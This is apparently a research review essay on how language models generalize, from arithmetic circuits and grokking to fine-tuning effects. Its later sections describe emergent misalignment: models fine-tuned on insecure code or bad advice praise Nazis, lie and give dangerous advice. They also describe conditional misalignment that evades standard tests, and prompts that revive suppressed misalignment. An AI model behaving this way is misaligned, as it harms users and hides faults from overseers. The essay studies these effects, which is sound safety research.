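- *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links sharing to performance. It locates a reference circuit separately and uses it to predict which individual problems a model will get right in another format.
- *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) sets out a direct test. It finds the most important neurons for symbols, word problems and code separately, then either keeps only the neurons they have in common or deletes them. If a model can calculate with these neurons alone and not without them, the three formats share a circuit.

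### Chaining two facts

A model could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that the state is Texas and then recalling its capital, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both at once. When they replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered Sacramento, which the memorised link couldn't produce.

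Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers on invented facts to find out how such a circuit develops. One task, composition, required the model to conclude from "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The data had 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The model saw all of these facts individually in training, but the researchers left 5% of them out of the combinations. The other task was comparison, such as deciding from two people's ages which of them is older.

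| Task | New combinations of the other facts | Combinations of the facts set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Learned by grokking | Never learned |
| Comparison | Learned by grokking | Learned |

In one composition run, the network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations was then at most 9.2%. It took about 50 times as long to become nearly perfect on them. On combinations of the facts that had been set aside, it had made no progress after 2 million steps.

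The researchers traced this difference to where the network stores its facts. In the composition task, the lower layers find Michelle, and the upper layers then look up her birth year. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of each fact that can be used in the second step. Training never used the held-out facts in that step, so nothing caused the network to copy them to the upper layers. In the comparison task, the network looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough.

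The composition circuit is general in Pope's sense because it handles all the combinations in the training data. It also works on new combinations of the same facts, but it has learned something narrower than the rule "look up the first answer, then look up a fact about it".

The network groks because the two-step circuit is more efficient than memorising. The training data in the run above contained 38,000 facts that could be combined and about 274,000 combinations of them. Memorising everything means storing about 312,000 items, while the two-step circuit needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals and leaves their ratio unchanged. As this predicts, a larger dataset did not speed up grokking relative to memorisation, but more combinations per fact did. With 18 combinations per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations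 before it had finished fitting the training data.

Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size. It still fits the efficiency theory if we allow the general circuit to become less efficient as the data grows. Unlike a circuit for modular addition, a circuit for combining facts has to store more facts when the dataset is larger.

### Does grokking create the reasoning path?

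He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* that grokking mostly extends a path that already exists. They used the same kind of data, but their transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so the second step can draw on the same stored facts as the first. To follow the reasoning, they converted the network's intermediate activations into scores for possible answers and checked whether the linking entity, such as Michelle, scored highest.

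This network did learn to combine the facts set aside. It fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to find the right linking entity for the facts set aside, and its final answers became reliable after about 1 million steps. The researchers then trained another network with extra examples that combined each of these facts with other facts, both as the first fact and as the second. This network learned to combine the facts set aside within 300,000 steps, and all its correct answers also went through the linking entity.

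He and colleagues conclude that the path forms early for facts that the network often has to combine, and that grokking gradually extends it to the rest. The comparison has a weakness, because the faster network had more informative data. It shows that better examples can replace long training, but not that longer training is useless when only the original data is available. Finding the same linking entity in two networks also doesn't prove that they carry out every step in the same way.

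Still, this is closer to the gradual broadening that Pope expected than anything researchers have seen in modular addition. A circuit that works for some facts comes to work for more of them, although the memorised combinations don't merge into it.

A late rise in accuracy doesn't guarantee that this path exists. The researchers saw what they call "fake" grokking when the extra examples used the set-aside facts only in second place. Accuracy still rose late, but the network no longer found the linking entity as a step towards its answers.

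They also tested whether the networks could reason with new facts by continuing training on 2,000 of them, together with 8,000 old facts and combinations of those old facts. A network with the two-step path could use a new fact in the first step straight away. When the new fact came second, the network often found the linking entity but then failed to answer, unless it was trained for much longer or on many more combinations. The network that had only appeared to grok memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. So even the better circuit had not fully separated the rule from the facts it had been trained to combine. These results cover only transformers that reuse their layers.

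### A lookup table of shallow circuits?

Some people who think about AI safety go further and describe a language model as something like an enormous lookup table of shallow circuits that can pass results to one another. Unlike Pope, they use "shallow" to mean that a circuit takes only a few steps in sequence, however many training examples it serves. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has one layer, so its circuit is shallow in this sense even though it works for every pair of inputs.

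One argument for the view is that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in a row it can take before it outputs a token. GPT-J, for example, has 28 layers. Another argument is that models often tackle a difficult problem by trying one familiar strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to design a new one. This is an informal observation about behaviour, though, and people do the same.

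The main reply is that many short steps can add up to a long calculation. A model that writes out its reasoning can use each token as input for the next, and its attention heads can also read activations from earlier positions. If circuits can be combined, together they can do things that none of them can do alone. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates (4 + 5) × 3, it uses the features that would normally make it answer 9 as a step towards 27.

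Gradient descent adds up small improvements on individual examples, so changes that help many examples have an advantage. Supporters of the view think this process biases networks towards local tricks, unlike evolution, which tries random changes and keeps those that help over a lifetime of different situations. Their argument is stronger for mechanisms that bring no benefit until they are nearly complete, because gradient descent then has no small improvement to follow.

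### What a mixture means for the hypothesis

Circuits can be more or less general in Pope's sense. The comparison below shows how many of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 each circuit could help with, and how many of the 199 possible answers it would leave open.

| Circuit | Sums it helps with | Answers it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "36 + 59 is 95" | 1 | 1 |
| "6 and 9 make a number ending in 5" | 200 | 19 |
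| "The answer is between 150 and 180" | 1,054 | 31 |
| "The first number is even" | 5,000 | 198 |
| Complete addition | 10,000 | 1 |

The rules in the middle are much broader than a stored answer, so finding them in large models supports the idea that training favours circuits that serve many examples. But like the separate frequencies in modular addition, they depend on other circuits to produce a correct answer.

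Pope also expected narrower circuits to keep merging into broader ones, but the evidence for that is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved between training steps 23,000 and 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually, and heuristics already produced most of the earliest copy's correct answers. The researchers found no sign that a different mechanism had come first or that a complete algorithm was taking over. They could not rule out an earlier stage of stored answers, because they began with the first copy that was good at arithmetic.

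The finished model still gets about 23% of these sums wrong, so a lack of remaining errors can't explain why the heuristics stayed separate. One possible explanation, based on the low-hanging fruit prior, is that adding or adjusting a heuristic is easier than replacing all of them. Sums may also be too rare in ordinary text to sufficiently reinforce a complete algorithm. Training the same model on many more sums and checking whether a single representation of the answer becomes dominant could help distinguish these explanations.

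## What does the hypothesis predict about fine-tuning?

Pope's hypothesis predicts how far the effects of fine-tuning will spread only if we also assume that a broad change to a model is easier to make than a narrow one. In that case, training a model to misbehave on one task should make it misbehave on others. Researchers have seen this happen, but how far the misbehaviour spreads depends on the model, the training data and the instructions that accompany the data.

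### Broad and narrow changes

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Suppose the dataset contains 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that has a security flaw. The model could learn narrowly to write flawed code when someone asks for code, or more broadly to harm users whatever they ask for.

Both changes help with all 6,000 examples, so Pope's count is the same for both. It favours either one over storing 6,000 flawed programs separately.

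Efficiency may break the tie. A pretrained model has read a great deal of harmful and harmless text, so it may already contain a mechanism that makes answers of all kinds more or less harmful. Strengthening that mechanism could take only a small change, while confining the effect to code would take something extra. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the logit for a harmful answer be

2b + c on coding prompts, and 2b on all other prompts

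where b is a broad weight and c a narrow one. Both start at zero, and fine-tuning raises the logit on coding prompts to 5. Gradient descent changes b twice as fast as c, so it ends with b = 2 and c = 1. The logit on all other prompts has then risen by 4, although no training example called for that. The narrow weight alone would have needed a norm of 5, compared with 2.24 for this solution. Even if the two weights had equally strong effects, half of the change would still spread.

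### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the intentions or interests of the people the model is supposed to serve.

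The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen afterwards because their results were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The change in behaviour was broad, but most answers stayed acceptable.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models, each with two random seeds. They compared every model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. Only two became more misaligned with both seeds, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. A general preference for broad changes should have produced the effect more often.

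Fine-tuning on other data produces emergent misalignment in much smaller models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The copies gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions between 27% and 35% of the time, so model size can't fully explain the negative results on code.

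The timing resembles grokking, an analogy that the original study also drew. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open models that became misaligned had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically detectable. But the misalignment may have begun to develop before it could be detected, as happened with the hidden progress in modular addition. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that the first training step already increased a 14-billion-parameter model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The size of the shift on each group of questions predicted later shifts fairly well. However, a first step on harmless chat shifted the preference even more, so this measure doesn't isolate the start of misalignment.

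### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

Soligo and co-authors (2026) compared general and narrow misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found the general solution much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability.

If a general solution fits the fine-tuning data with a smaller change in the parameters, its advantage is close to circuit efficiency as Varma and colleagues define it, but measured by the norm of the change instead of the norm of the whole network. Many of these experiments freeze the original parameters and train only a small set of additional ones. An advantage in stability would be closer to Pope's idea that disturbing the parameters harms shallow circuits more. Neither advantage depends on the general solution fitting more training examples, because the narrow solution also fits them all.

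Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No run was meaningfully better aligned than another unless it had fitted the training data less well. A narrow solution may still exist, since changing the schedule is a rather indirect way to look for one.

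Nadaf tried to prevent the broad change by removing part of the model's internal signals. He compared the model's activity on identical text after telling it the speaker was reckless and after telling it the speaker was careful. Before any fine-tuning, the differences were similar in four unrelated subjects, including code. When he removed the directions these differences shared throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model made it misaligned without any fine-tuning. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can act on a broad mechanism that already exists. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so he had no narrow solution to compare with the broad one.

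Haseeb and Tahir ranked the attention heads in each of their three models by how much they contributed to misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for every model. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those from the original model cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. Replacing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect. The final test used only nine questions, but it suggests that different narrow datasets can strengthen much the same circuit.

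Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that no universal circuit of this kind exists and that the change spreads mainly to similar prompts. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's activity on the training prompts and 822 test prompts. The closer the activity on a test prompt was to the average for the training prompts, the more harmful the model's answers to it became after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each.

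They also rewrote the same content in a different format, for example by turning medical advice into code, which reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice (a cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Haseeb and Tahir's three datasets all consisted of advice, so the heads shared across those datasets are compatible with this result.

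If prompts with similar activity also have overlapping gradients, a change will spread to similar prompts and weaken as prompts become less similar, as it would in lazy training. This pattern would not require gradient descent to prefer broad solutions.

### When the training data contain counterexamples

Pope's count does give a prediction when the data include both good and bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison and 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The count favours a circuit that adds poison only to fish, because it is right on all the examples, while one that always adds poison is right on 20% and one that never does is right on 80%.

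The model behaved roughly as this predicts. It gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It had learned something narrower than "harm people" but broader than "poison fish recipes". Other mixtures gave similar results:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | Misaligned answers to prompts that resemble the bad examples |
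|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the first two cases, the only resemblance was an instruction to write the answer as Python text. Dubiński and colleagues call the result conditional misalignment and warn that a model can have it and still pass standard tests.

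In the third case, the insecure code is the same as in the original experiment and there are no counterexamples, but the users ask for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security course. Betley and co-authors suggested that this prevents broad misalignment because the answers no longer imply bad intentions. If so, the rule a model learns depends on what the examples imply as well as on the answers themselves.

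This effect varies between models. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o, misalignment stayed at 0.3% even with a teaching prompt. In Nadaf's smaller model, the teaching version produced slightly more misaligned answers than the original (4.5–8.0% compared with 1.8–5.2%).

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also keep a behaviour from spreading by asking for it during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

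The same method reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly lowered the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on insecure code, on cheating at tests, and on odd tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction. Of all these experiments, this one came closest to a narrow solution.

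Pope's count can't explain this, because the instruction changes none of the answers. A broad tendency to do harm would still help with every example of insecure code. The size of the gradients explains it better. If an instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 1% to 90% before training begins, the push towards that word falls from 0.99 to 0.1, because the push shrinks as the word becomes more probable. Little is left to learn about Spanish, while the capitals still produce a full-sized push. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in general.

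Three further results support this explanation:

- An instruction worded much like an effective one, but with no mention of flawed code, did not reduce misalignment. A distinctive phrase in every example is therefore not enough.
- Tan and colleagues first taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, which it hadn't done before. A similar test with capitals worked less well.
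- In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), the more strongly an instruction brought out a trait before training, the more it tended to suppress that trait afterwards. One model learned to be playful from answers that were both playful and brief, with almost none of the brevity.

However, prompts can often still bring the behaviour out. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" instruction and found that harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", brought the misalignment back, though they had no such effect on the original model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts recover more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the inoculation. Resemblance to the inoculation instruction matters more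 than meaning here, since even a negated version often brought the behaviour back in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which applies the method at an earlier stage of training.

Less surprising training data also help with this. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When another model had written the wrong answers, repeating the instruction after training made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The figure was 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself.

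### Which general rule?

Pope ended his original post by considering what a preference for generality could mean for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He suggested that capable systems might develop their own tendency to generalise, in addition to the bias of gradient descent, because generalising helps with so many problems. He saw signs of such a tendency in people, who are drawn to religions, ideologies and conspiracy theories that explain much of the world with one idea.

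Pope thought this could turn out well or badly. Philosophers have tried to extend particular moral judgements into a universal theory of ethics, and if AI systems are inclined to do the same, developers might steer them towards good values. But nobody knows what kind of generalising tendency a system would acquire. Pope expected systems at a human level of ability to use abstractions much like ours, because those apply most often. More capable systems might find abstractions that apply even more widely and that people don't share. Early results could therefore be encouraging but depend on shared abstractions that disappear as systems improve.

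The fine-tuning experiments offer limited support for the hopeful reading. Training on 10,000 harmless chats nearly eliminated the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused on ordinary questions, so good behaviour can spread too. But those chats covered many subjects, so they are a weaker test than a narrow set of good examples. The experiments also can't test Pope's worry about unfamiliar abstractions, because people easily recognise the behaviours that spread.

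A more basic objection to both readings is that we can't predict from a preference for general rules which general rule a model will learn. One dataset that Dubiński and colleagues used had 90 answers about personal matters that each matched a fact about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Individually, the answers revealed nothing harmful. Yet GPT-4.1 learned to identify as Hitler and gave misaligned answers when a prompt used the same unusual format as those examples. Pope's count favours a single rule over 90 separate answers, but "be Hitler" fits the examples no better than "give these answers when asked these questions in this format".

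The model's existing associations with the examples seem to determine which of such rules it learns. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) cites a case in which fine-tuning a model on outdated names for birds made it behave as if it were in the 19th century in other contexts too. The paper's own experiments show that developers can create such associations by training a model on documents that attribute two behaviours to the same character. Fine-tuning the model on one behaviour can then bring out the other.

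Even "misalignment" covers several different rules. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had increased. Domingues and colleagues say researchers still disagree about why misalignment spreads so broadly. Explanations based on an existing persona, the intentions implied by the data and the training process make competing predictions, but researchers have tested them on different models and datasets, so the results are hard to compare.
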